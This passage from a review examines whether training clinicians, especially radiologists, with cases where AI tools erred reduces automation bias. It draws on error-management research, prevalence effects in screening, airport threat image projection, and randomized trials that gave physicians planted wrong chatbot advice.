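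None of these studies changed the AI after people had learned about it. But Li and Steyvers report exactly how they generated the AI's confidence in their experiment, so we can calculate what such a change could do. Suppose a person has learned to accept the overconfident AI's outputs only when its confidence is above 75%, and an update then turns it into the standard version. If she keeps her old cut-off, she will reject about 58% of the correct outputs, while the best cut-off would reject only about 2%. If an update instead turns the standard version into the overconfident one, and she keeps the 50% cut-off that suited the standard version, she will accept about half of the wrong outputs.

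Participants in the experiment got immediate feedback, so they would probably have noticed the change and adjusted within a few dozen rounds. A radiologist gets far less feedback and could keep using the outdated cut-off for a long time. Training on the old version would then have made her worse at using the new one, unless someone told her what had changed.

### What practice with one's own errors adds

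General research on learning from errors is more encouraging about transfer. In error-management training, trainees explore a task with little guidance, and trainers encourage them to make errors and learn from them. More conventional courses try to prevent errors. Much of this research concerns skills such as using new software.

In *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a 2008 meta-analysis, Keith and Frese combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. On average, error-management training improved performance by 0.44 standard deviations compared with other training, so the average trainee did better than about 67% of people in the comparison groups. The advantage was 0.56 for performance after the training. For tasks structurally different from those in the training, it was 0.80, which puts the average trainee ahead of about 79% of people in the comparison groups. Both active exploration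 and the encouragement to make errors contributed to the benefit.

The advantage may not appear until after the course. In one of the experiments in *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, a dissertation, trainees who avoided errors did better during the training, but those who had made errors did better on new tasks. An evaluation that tested radiologists only on the films from their course could therefore favour the wrong method. In another experiment, Keith and a colleague had 55 students learn a computer program to study how trainees regulate themselves when things go wrong. If self-regulation is the skill that people carry over, it could help with many kinds of error.

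These results apply only partly to failure-case training, because the trainees made the errors themselves and then found out how to do better, whereas in failure-case training the AI makes the initial error. A radiologist who only watches a presentation of the software's mistakes doesn't make any herself. If she has to commit to an answer first, she may follow the software, find out that both were wrong and work out what she overlooked, which is much closer to what the trainees did. That is a good reason to let clinicians judge each case before the teacher reveals the AI's error.

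The new tasks in the meta-analysis also tested whether people could perform a skill in a new situation, such as using an unfamiliar function of a program. Spotting an unfamiliar AI failure is different because there may be nothing on the screen to show that something is wrong. According to the dissertation, error-management training tended to help more on tasks with clear feedback (0.57 standard deviations). A teacher can provide such feedback during the course, but not when the clinician meets a new kind of failure at work.

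## Evidence on how long the effect lasts

Most experiments on failure-case training followed people for only minutes or hours. The AutoCAMS experiments on missed alarms and early false diagnoses each ended on the day people first saw the aid fail. The longest gap between training and test was a week, in the control-room experiment. None of these experiments shows what a clinician would retain after months of using a tool that usually works.

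Longer-term evidence comes from courses that teach people to avoid biases in their own reasoning, and from airports, which show baggage screeners artificial threats throughout their careers.

### Why the effect should fade

Reichenbach and colleagues found that failures change people's trust and checking more than correct recommendations do. But correct recommendations are far more common, and about 20 of them offset one failure. By then, the groups with and without an early failure made almost the same number of errors. If trust recovered at that rate in a hospital, the effect of a training session with five AI failures would wear off in about two days for a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day with AI.

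Checking may last longer than distrust, as it did in AutoCAMS, but it rarely finds an error. If the AI is wrong on 2% of scans and a careful check catches half of those errors, 99 of every 100 checks will find nothing. At 30 seconds per check, a radiologist spends 50 minutes for every error she finds, and she may well decide that her other patients need that time more.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

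People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured this effect in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, they mixed 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Even with these extra cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session.

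The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False positives were more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), but the difference was not statistically significant. With cancers rather than AI errors as the target, these rates give a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, while c falls from 0.16 to −0.28. So the radiologists needed less evidence to report a cancer in the laboratory, and they may also have been better at recognizing one.

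The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But people may concentrate harder when they know researchers will score them.

A good AI could strengthen the prevalence effect on the mammograms it clears. Suppose 7 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and the AI flags 6 of them along with 60 healthy women. About 9% of the flagged mammograms then show cancer, compared with 1 of the other 934. A reader who gets used to this will probably want more evidence before she reports a cancer on a mammogram the AI has cleared. That is sensible for the 933 cleared mammograms from healthy women, but it makes the one missed cancer harder to find.

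The prevalence effect does not appear in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. In some experiments, people instead begin to count more ambiguous items as targets when real ones become rare. Feedback may affect which shift occurs, and *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines its role.

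Prevalence also complicates the evaluation of failure-case training, because errors are unusually frequent in a teaching session. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an earlier experiment in which people searched X-ray images of luggage. Only 2% of the bags contained a target, but the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 bags in which half did, with feedback. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d') stayed about the same. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that these researchers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and that only the bursts improved the detection of rare targets.

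Chen and Howe note that the effects of a burst wear off over a few dozen cases. If the same is true of AI errors, radiologists who take a test straight after a failure-case session may do well partly because they have just seen so many errors. They could lose that part of the gain within a day's work.

### The exposure gap

A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day with an AI that is wrong on 2% of them encounters about one AI error a day, or about 220 a year if she works 220 days. She learns of far fewer, because a tumour that she and the software both missed may be found only months later, perhaps at a different hospital.

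How reliable the AI seems to her depends on how many of its errors she hears about:

apparent error rate = true error rate × share of errors she learns about

Suppose a clinician learns of only one in 20 of the AI's errors (an invented figure) and assumes that all its other outputs were right. She knows of 11 errors in 11,000 scans, so the AI seems to be wrong on only 0.1% of them.

This gap could erase the effect of a course and even lead her to overestimate the AI's accuracy. Suppose a failure-case session has lowered her estimate of that accuracy to 80%, and the estimate carries the weight of 30 cases. By the updating rule used earlier, a month of 1,000 scans with one known error would raise it to 1,023/1,030, or 99.3%, which is higher than the true 98%. If she had promptly learned of all 20 errors that month, her estimate would be 97.5%. Real people give failures more weight than this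 rule does, so they might not overestimate its accuracy by as much, but their estimates would still rest on incomplete evidence.

She is also more likely to learn about the software's false marks than about the tumours it misses. She can dismiss a mark on a nipple shadow at once, but she gets no such immediate feedback about a tumour that she and the software both overlooked. If radiologists judge each function of the aid separately, as people did in AutoCAMS, daily work may keep them aware that the software's marks can be wrong, but they may forget that it can also miss a tumour.

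Some failures are too rare for people to learn about from their own experience. Slides from the National Academies describe an automation failure with a rate of 0.1% in the population, which the typical user never encounters. A failure pattern that affects one scan in 10,000 would come up about once a year for a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day. A department of 30 such radiologists would see about 33 cases a year, which would be enough to teach from if the department found and pooled them.

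### What people retain from training against bias

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, trained people once to avoid several cognitive biases, then retested them 8 weeks later in one experiment and 12 weeks later in another. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. Of the biases, this is probably the most relevant to a radiologist who has just seen the AI's answer.

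Participants either watched a half-hour video or played a detective game for about an hour. The video explained the biases and how to counter them. The game also led players to make biased decisions, told them how biased they had been, and gave them practice problems with feedback. In that respect, it resembled a failure-case session in which clinicians commit to an answer before learning that the AI was wrong.

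The table shows how far people's overall bias scores fell compared with their scores before the training.

| Training | Straight afterwards | At the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Game, retest after 8 weeks | 46% | 35% |
| Video, retest after 8 weeks | 19% | 20% |
| Game, retest after 12 weeks | 32% | 24% |
| Video, retest after 12 weeks | 26% | 19% |

By the retest, the game had lost about a quarter of its effect in both experiments. Its effect on confirmation bias alone fell by nearly half, from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.58. Players also showed less confirmation bias at the retest on kinds of problem that the game had not taught.

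In each experiment, about 19% of those who finished the laboratory session did not complete the retest (47 of 243 in the first and 46 of 238 in the second). If they had forgotten more than the others, the table overstates how much people retained. Every participant received some training, so part of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests repeatedly.

People's ability to recognize the biases faded faster than the improvement in their decisions. Eight weeks after playing the game, they had kept about 54% of their gain on a test of recognizing biases, but 75% of the reduction in bias in their own answers. The video initially taught people to recognize the biases better than the game did, but it reduced bias in their answers less. A hospital that only quizzed radiologists on their AI's weaknesses could therefore choose the less effective course and misjudge how long its effect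 lasted.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the same game would affect a decision that people did not connect with the training. They offered it to business students at HEC Paris, who also had to solve a case in one of their regular classes. Each student decided whether a racing team should start a race or withdraw. The right answer was to withdraw, because two graphs together showed that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold. Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. (The abstract originally described this as a 29% reduction. The journal's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives 19%, which matches the percentages.)

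It is less clear how long the benefit lasted. Among students who had played the game at most 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played it 43 to 52 days earlier. This difference was not statistically significant, so Sellier and colleagues found no evidence that the effect had weakened. But only 57 students had the longer gap, and their rate is not significantly different from the untrained students' 72.2% either, so the benefit might have lasted or mostly disappeared.

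Students chose their own training sessions, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Those who trained before the case scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, although the training might have caused that. The result held when the researchers adjusted for these scores, and when they compared only students who had trained within three days before or after the case.

A more cautious student would also have done better, because racing was not the right choice in any version of the case. The trained students were less confident in their answers, so caution may explain some of the result. Sellier and colleagues instead credit better hypothesis testing, because trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, but caution could also have led them to give fewer. *PsyPost's Rewiring decision making* notes that this is a single field experiment and needs replication.

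Other training against bias seems to have had briefer effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) describes the reductions in bias as fairly modest and typically lasting a few weeks.

Training people to catch AI errors may be even harder. The business students could find the right answer in the case materials, but a scan may not contain enough information to show that the AI is wrong. Radiologists also go back to a tool that is nearly always right, which gives them repeated evidence against what the training taught them. The students met no comparable evidence against what they learned from the game.

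### Continued exposure at airport checkpoints

Airports face a similar problem, because screeners almost never see a bomb in real luggage. Many use threat image projection, software that inserts artificial threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags during normal work. The inserted threats are mainly guns, knives and improvised bombs, according to *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018). A message appears if the screener misses one. Screeners also get a message when they detect an inserted threat or raise an alarm over a bag that has none, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

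The inserted images make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback that real bags seldom provide. According to the 2018 study, they increase screeners' attention and motivation. It is much harder to measure whether they help screeners find real bombs, because there are so few.

Experiments on prevalence give some reason to expect a benefit. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each bag as targets become rarer. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that even trained screeners miss rare targets. According to Chen and Howe, bursts of frequent targets in that study made screeners both readier to report a threat and better at telling threats from harmless objects.

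Inserted threats can look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes weapons that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle above neatly packed belongings. Screeners who learn to notice such flaws will get good feedback without getting better at finding real weapons.

Another possible drawback is more false alarms, which Chen and Howe found when they tested a similar method in simulated breast screening. In the Australian programme they wanted to improve, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe proposed having only one person read each image and use the time saved to read extra images, all containing a target, with feedback. In their more realistic experiment, volunteers who were mostly students looked for fuzzy discs that represented tumours. The extra images raised the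 share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers probably found more targets, but their false-alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%, and their d' did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

Their result is weaker evidence against inserting a few AI errors into a radiologist's work. They removed the second reader at the same time as they added the extra targets, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the extra targets. They also made targets about ten times as common, whereas a hospital could insert far fewer.

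### What a clinical version would have to solve

A hospital could insert old scans that its AI got wrong among a radiologist's usual cases, show the AI's output as usual, and reveal the correct answer after she files her report. Two such scans a week would add 0.8% to the workload of a radiologist who reads 250 a week. Over a 44-week working year, she would learn of 88 AI errors this way, in addition to the 11 she would have learned of anyway in the earlier example.

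Evans and colleagues have shown that hospitals can insert old cases without radiologists noticing. They gave each mammogram a fictitious name, identification number and history, and kept it out of the official records. No radiologist reported recognizing an inserted case. The work was laborious, but they suggest that a routine version could help hospitals monitor quality. Using real scans would also avoid a problem in airport screening, where inserted weapons can appear to float in the image. The patient's history and earlier images would still have to match the inserted scan.

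After every software update, the hospital would need to remove the cases that the new version gets right, so that the errors stay current. It should also insert cases with correct outputs, so that radiologists don't start rejecting the AI's answer by habit. A false alarm at an airport usually means another look at a bag, but in breast screening it can mean recalling a healthy woman for more tests, so the hospital would have to monitor recall rates among its real patients.

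Emergency scans would be a bad place to start. A radiologist who thinks she has found a bleed in the brain may phone the ward immediately, and reading a fictitious patient's scan could delay her reading of a real one. Screening mammograms are safer, because radiologists often read them in batches, hours or days after the examination.

Airports often use the inserted threats to measure screeners' performance, and radiologists may resist a system that measures theirs. Individual scores would also be imprecise. If a radiologist caught 60% of 88 inserted errors, her true hit rate could be ten percentage points higher or lower. Results for a whole department would be more reliable and could help measure how long the effect of training lasts. A hospital could give a failure-case course to a randomly chosen half of its radiologists, insert the same kinds of cases into everyone's work for a year,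 and compare hit rates and false-alarm rates month by month.

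## Trials that give trained clinicians wrong AI advice

Researchers can test whether a course protects clinicians from an AI's mistakes by giving them wrong AI advice afterwards and seeing how they respond. Several recent trials have done something like this, mostly with written cases, and found that clinicians are vulnerable to wrong advice even after a course on AI. But no published trial seems to have randomly assigned some clinicians to practise with AI failures and others to practise without them, and then tested both groups on wrong advice. The existing trials therefore don't establish whether failure-case training would make clinicians less vulnerable.

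### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial of AI-trained physicians that Sánchez reviews. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation on each case, along with their usual resources. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 randomly chosen physicians. The other 22 got recommendations without errors.

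For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Every part of the answer counted toward the score, according to *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the team's registered plan in the AEA RCT Registry. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

Physicians who received only correct recommendations scored an average of 84.9%, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. This difference was probably larger because a physician who adopts a wrong diagnosis can still earn marks for the rest of the answer.

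These averages understate how badly physicians did on the three cases with planted errors, because both groups had correct advice on the other three. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole difference came from the cases with errors. Physicians given the errors would then have scored about 62% for the most likely diagnosis on those cases, compared with 90.5% for physicians with correct advice. Some physicians may also have noticed an error and then begun to doubt correct recommendations, in which case part of the loss came from under-reliance.

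About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors did not affect the others, those who consulted it lost about 20 points on average over the six cases.

The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but some of it could have occurred because physicians given wrong recommendations lacked the correct ones that the control group had. Even a physician who spotted every planted error would have had to solve three of the cases without help.

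That help can raise scores considerably. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 AI-trained physicians worked through up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If help raised scores as much in the later trial, losing it on half of the cases would lower them by about 14 points, which is the whole effect. The 14 points therefore should not be read as a measure of how often the physicians were misled. This calculation doesn't show that they caught the errors, though, because the two trials probably differed in the difficulty of their cases and in the model.

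A group given no advice would show whether wrong advice does harm beyond the loss of good advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, included such a group in a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve on no explanation, so the wrong advice itself did harm in that trial. But novices are much easier to mislead than physicians, and these students had not taken the Lahore course.

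### What the course can and cannot be blamed for

In the Lahore trial, physicians were still susceptible to wrong AI advice after a 20-hour AI literacy course. The researchers randomized the advice, but as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

The 14-point loss among trained physicians doesn't show whether the course helped. Measuring its effect would have required both trained and untrained physicians, with half of each group receiving the planted errors. If untrained physicians had lost 22 points when half of the recommendations were wrong, the course would have reduced the loss by 8 points, but if they had lost only 8, it would have increased the loss by 6 points.

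The second possibility is plausible because a course on what language models can do and how to write good prompts may well lead physicians to use them more, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, which did not test training, access to GPT-4 barely changed the scores of 50 physicians (76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. The AI-trained physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial gained far more from access to a model. That is what one would expect if training increased reliance, but the comparison is only suggestive because the cases, the countries and the physicians' unaided scores all differed.

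A course can be useful even if trained physicians lose more accuracy to wrong advice than untrained physicians do. For example, untrained physicians might score 60% with correct advice and 52% with some wrong advice, while trained physicians score 85% and 71%. The trained physicians would lose 14 points rather than 8 but still do better in both conditions, so someone who saw only the losses could reject a useful course.

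The trial also provides little evidence about failure-case training in particular, so it shouldn't be cited to show that exposure to failures doesn't work. The course covered the capabilities of language models, prompt engineering and critical evaluation of AI output. Only critical evaluation would normally involve wrong outputs, and the published descriptions don't list the hours spent on it. An instructor can also teach it with a checklist, without letting physicians accept a wrong answer and then learn that it was wrong. The trial's entry rule, reproduced in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice. But practice with a chatbot that mostly gives good answers is closer to the faultless practice in AutoCAMS than to practice with failures.

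### A traffic light for each case

The same group then tried to help trained physicians at the moment they read the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June, reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Participants again needed at least ten hours of training, including hands-on practice in evaluating a model's output, according to DecenTrialz's page of the same title. Everyone diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

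This time both groups received recommendations that included errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw a cue with two parts. The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, meant to give physicians realistic expectations. The second was a rating of the recommendation for that case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging ratings from three language models of different families.

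Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All of them had taken a course, so the training had evidently left room for improvement. The result also supports the view that automation bias caused some of the loss in the first trial. The cue did not supply a diagnosis, so these physicians must have made better use of the same advice and their own knowledge.

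The gain from the cue in the second trial was about half the size of the 14-point drop that wrong advice caused in the first. But the second trial used a newer model and different physicians, so the 14-point figure may not apply to it, and it had no group with error-free advice, so the share of the loss that the cue recovered is unknown. The interval is also wide enough to include a gain of only one or two points.

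The trial can't separate the effects of the cue's two parts. The case-by-case rating seems more likely to have produced the result, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case, so physicians couldn't use it to decide which recommendations to doubt. The figure may even have misled them, since half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors and ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy was presumably well above 50%.

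When half of the advice is wrong, physicians can raise their scores just by becoming more suspicious, so some of the gain might have come from the cue making them nervous. Scoring the cases with right and wrong recommendations separately would show whether this happened.

Errors would be harder for the traffic light to detect in everyday use. The researchers wrote errors into recommendations, and other language models may spot such errors fairly easily. When a model makes its own mistake, the case that misled it may mislead the other three models in the same way. The light would then be green because all four agreed on the wrong diagnosis.

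The result suggests that failure-case training should aim to improve detection. The traffic light flagged doubtful advice and left physicians to correct it, which many apparently could do, at least in part. A course would have to teach them to recognize doubtful advice themselves, from the case and the recommendation, without help from three other models. If physicians know enough to correct errors once someone points them out, a course that improved their detection could help about as much as the traffic light did. A course that only taught them to expect errors would not teach them which recommendations to doubt.

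### Ten correct suggestions first

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious breast images look. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions, which the researchers called the training set, were all correct, which in effect made them the reverse of failure-case training. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

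The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Experience | Correct AI suggestion | Wrong AI suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong on more than half of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested a category that was too high.

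These figures are a poor estimate of how often radiologists would be misled at work. As Sánchez notes, the AI was simulated, 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a real product would make, and no patient depended on the answers. The comparison is also between wrong advice and right advice, as in the first Lahore trial. An inexperienced radiologist might have been right on fewer than 79.7% of the mammograms without any advice, so part of the drop to 19.8% may reflect the loss of correct advice.

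The first ten suggestions probably made the radiologists more trusting, as intended, but the experiment can't show by how much because every radiologist began with the same kind of suggestions. A second group could have seen two or three wrong suggestions among the first ten, learned the correct category after each, and then read the same 40 mammograms. Reichenbach and colleagues made roughly this comparison with engineering students using AutoCAMS, and fewer of those who had seen an early failure followed a later false diagnosis. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with radiologists, although it would have required little more than a different set of ten images.

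Dratsch has suggested safeguards that don't involve exposing users to AI errors. He told RSNA that showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions could all help.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice but believed it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If clinicians defer to advice in general, teaching them about weaknesses specific to AI will address only part of the problem, and practice in checking any second opinion might help more.

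### Knowing the medicine

Experience partly protected Dratsch's radiologists, and in a smaller and more artificial study it seemed to give almost complete protection. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases as written reports. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and an interpretation, which was right for about half of the cases a resident saw and wrong for the rest. Every case had one version with right AI output and one with wrong, and the researchers randomly assigned residents to one of two sets, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the results.

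The ten residents in their first three years recommended the correct management in 77.3% of cases when the AI was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cases describing cancers, their accuracy was 92% and 48%. The ten more advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost as well across all cases when the AI was wrong (89.3%) as when it was right (90.7%).

The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave correct estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1. Early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3. They had some sense that the wrong estimates were less trustworthy but often followed them anyway.

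The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a resident who understood the report could see that something was wrong. A subtle error in an actual image might have fooled the advanced residents too, just as wrong suggestions fooled the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. The researchers also could not randomize experience, and the advanced residents differed from the juniors in years of general training as well as in the rotation.

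Clinicians need to know enough to recognize a wrong AI output before they can reject it. Early-stage residents graded only 57.3% of cases correctly even when the AI's estimate was right, so many of them could not have checked it reliably, however suspicious they were. More teaching in breast imaging might prevent more of their errors than exposure to AI failures would. A trial of failure-case training should therefore include clinicians at different levels, because the same course could help advanced residents detect errors but only lower beginners' trust in the AI.

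### Students who could not tell help from harm

Medical schools have started to combine lectures on AI with supervised use of it. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues tried this with 185 second-year students who had not yet begun clinical placements (*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 2026). After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students worked through a diagnostic case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot, then rated how much it had influenced them.

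Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26, and did not change for 94. On average, the students did better with the chatbot, and the weakest gained most. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, since a student with a poor first ranking has more room to improve and a student with a perfect one cannot improve.

Students whose rankings improved and students whose rankings got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence. The ratings support this only indirectly, because a student can correctly report that the chatbot changed her mind without believing the change was for the better. Asking students whether they trusted their first or second ranking more would have tested this directly.

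All the students attended the lecture before the exercise, so the exercise can't show whether the lecture helped. At most, it shows that a lecture on AI's limitations didn't prevent 26 of 185 students from replacing a better answer with a worse one. Those 26 had the experience that failure-case training depends on, provided somebody told them they had made this mistake. The researchers recommend pairing such cases with a teacher-led debriefing, and the application already records what each student believed before and after the advice. A teacher could show students their own two rankings next to the correct diagnosis, which they might remember better than a stranger's mistake.

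### What would have to change when the AI misses a cancer

In the trials above, the AI gave clinicians wrong information. The experiment by Taib and colleagues, described at the start, also covered omission errors. Its readers missed more cancers with the AI than they did unaided, so the lack of help from the AI can't explain the extra misses. Inexperience can't explain them either, since the readers' median experience was 14 years.

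Using eye-tracking, Taib and colleagues found that readers' eyes came to rest on the images of missed cancers 0.44 times a second, down from 0.47. Pesapane attributes the drop in detection to this change, writing that the visual search itself contracted. But the rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers caught fell by 45%. Looking less can't account for most of that loss unless the missing glances were precisely the ones that would have landed on the tumour. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, like the AutoCAMS students who opened the decisive reading and failed to take it in. Analysing how long readers looked at each missed tumour would help to separate these explanations.

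Readers who don't look at the tumour need training to complete their usual search before they consult the AI, while those who look and dismiss it need training to change how they interpret the absence of an AI mark. Showing readers tumours that they saw and the AI missed seems a natural way to do the latter.

Hall quotes the team as saying that readers' search changed only when the AI was wrong. This probably reflects what the AI displayed rather than an ability to sense its errors. A correct mark sits on a tumour that readers would have examined anyway, whereas a missed tumour has no mark to draw their attention. It is more useful to compare the missed cancers with normal mammograms that the AI correctly left unmarked, since readers can't tell the two apart at work. The test set had only six such normal mammograms, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

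Because the two look alike, training would have to change how readers treat all mammograms without marks, which could add a lot of reading time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in the experiment took a median of 25 seconds over a case with no marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more. In the earlier example of 1,000 women, the AI cleared 934 mammograms, one of which showed a cancer. Spending nine more seconds on each would take about two hours and twenty minutes and give readers a second chance to find that one cancer. A department might accept this, but it would lose some of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

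False marks caused no comparable harm, although readers' eyes rested on those images slightly more briefly with the AI (0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56). A course built around false marks would therefore focus on errors that experienced readers already handle fairly well. These readers needed practice with cancers the AI missed, although such cases are harder to collect.

Taib's team focuses more on the software than on its users. They suggest that manufacturers set the marking threshold to minimize missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks, but avoid adding so many marks that reading slows down. In one of two accompanying editorials, Paola Clauser asks for research on making radiologists aware of automation bias, with particular attention to residents. These proposals are compatible, though awareness alone may achieve no more than a warning does.

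### The trial that nobody has run

*Do as AI say*, an experiment on how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, already proposed a calibration phase in which a library of selected cases shows clinicians a system's strengths and weaknesses. It described the form this phase should take as an open research question. Sánchez's review searched four databases up to August 2026 and includes only one randomized trial that bears on whether training protects physicians from wrong advice. This was the first Lahore trial, which had no untrained group. His selection was not exhaustive, so he may have missed a small trial.

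In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, one group heard before a classification task that the AI could make mistakes, and another did not. Afterwards, 93% of the warned group reported having noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. The experiment included an unwarned group for comparison, which Skitka's and the AutoCAMS studies lacked. But it tested the effect of being told about errors, not of experiencing them, and people who have heard that errors exist may be more willing to report having seen some.

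A trial with clinicians would not have to be enormous. Suppose that clinicians who have only had a warning follow 50% of wrong outputs, and that failure-case training cuts this to 35%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

decisions needed per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.35, which gives about 166 decisions per group. One clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other, so six decisions from one person provide less information than one each from six people. If each clinician judges six wrong outputs and those judgments have a correlation of 0.2, the number doubles to about 333 decisions, or 56 clinicians, per group. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more clinicians, as would reliably checking whether the trained group also rejected more correct advice.

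About 112 clinicians is more than the Lahore team recruited for either trial, but slightly fewer than for both together. Their second trial already has most of what this study would need, including trained physicians, a mix of right and wrong recommendations, and markers who don't know which group each physician was in. The researchers could replace the traffic light with an hour of practice beforehand. One group would commit to diagnoses with the model's help and be told each time it had misled them. The other would practise on the same cases with correct recommendations and hear a warning about the same kinds of error. The test could then follow the design set out earlier.

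## Evaluations of AI-literacy curricula for clinicians and radiologists

Hospitals, medical schools and professional societies run AI-literacy courses, most much shorter than the 20 hours the Lahore physicians completed. Participants usually feel more confident afterwards, and some score higher on tests about AI. Very few evaluations check whether participants get better at catching AI errors.

### What the courses teach

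One well-documented example is the course at the University Medical Center Groningen that van Kooten, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe in *A framework to integrate artificial intelligence training into radiology residency programs*. They built it in five steps: they assembled a team of engineers and radiologists, surveyed the residents, set learning goals, chose teaching methods, and ran and evaluated a pilot. Eleven senior residents and one radiologist attended for 24 hours over three days.

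Participants spent about nine hours on how AI systems work, nine on using AI in research, and six on commercial software and its place in daily work. They learned how to measure an algorithm's accuracy, built an algorithm themselves, watched a vendor's demonstration, and discussed billing, law and ethics. One session on clinical uses covered the limitations of AI among other topics, but the published programme lists no session on cases that an AI got wrong. Only two of the 12 participants named building an algorithm as one of the most useful parts. In the survey beforehand, one resident asked the teachers not to analyse neural networks in detail, and Pesapane gives the same advice.

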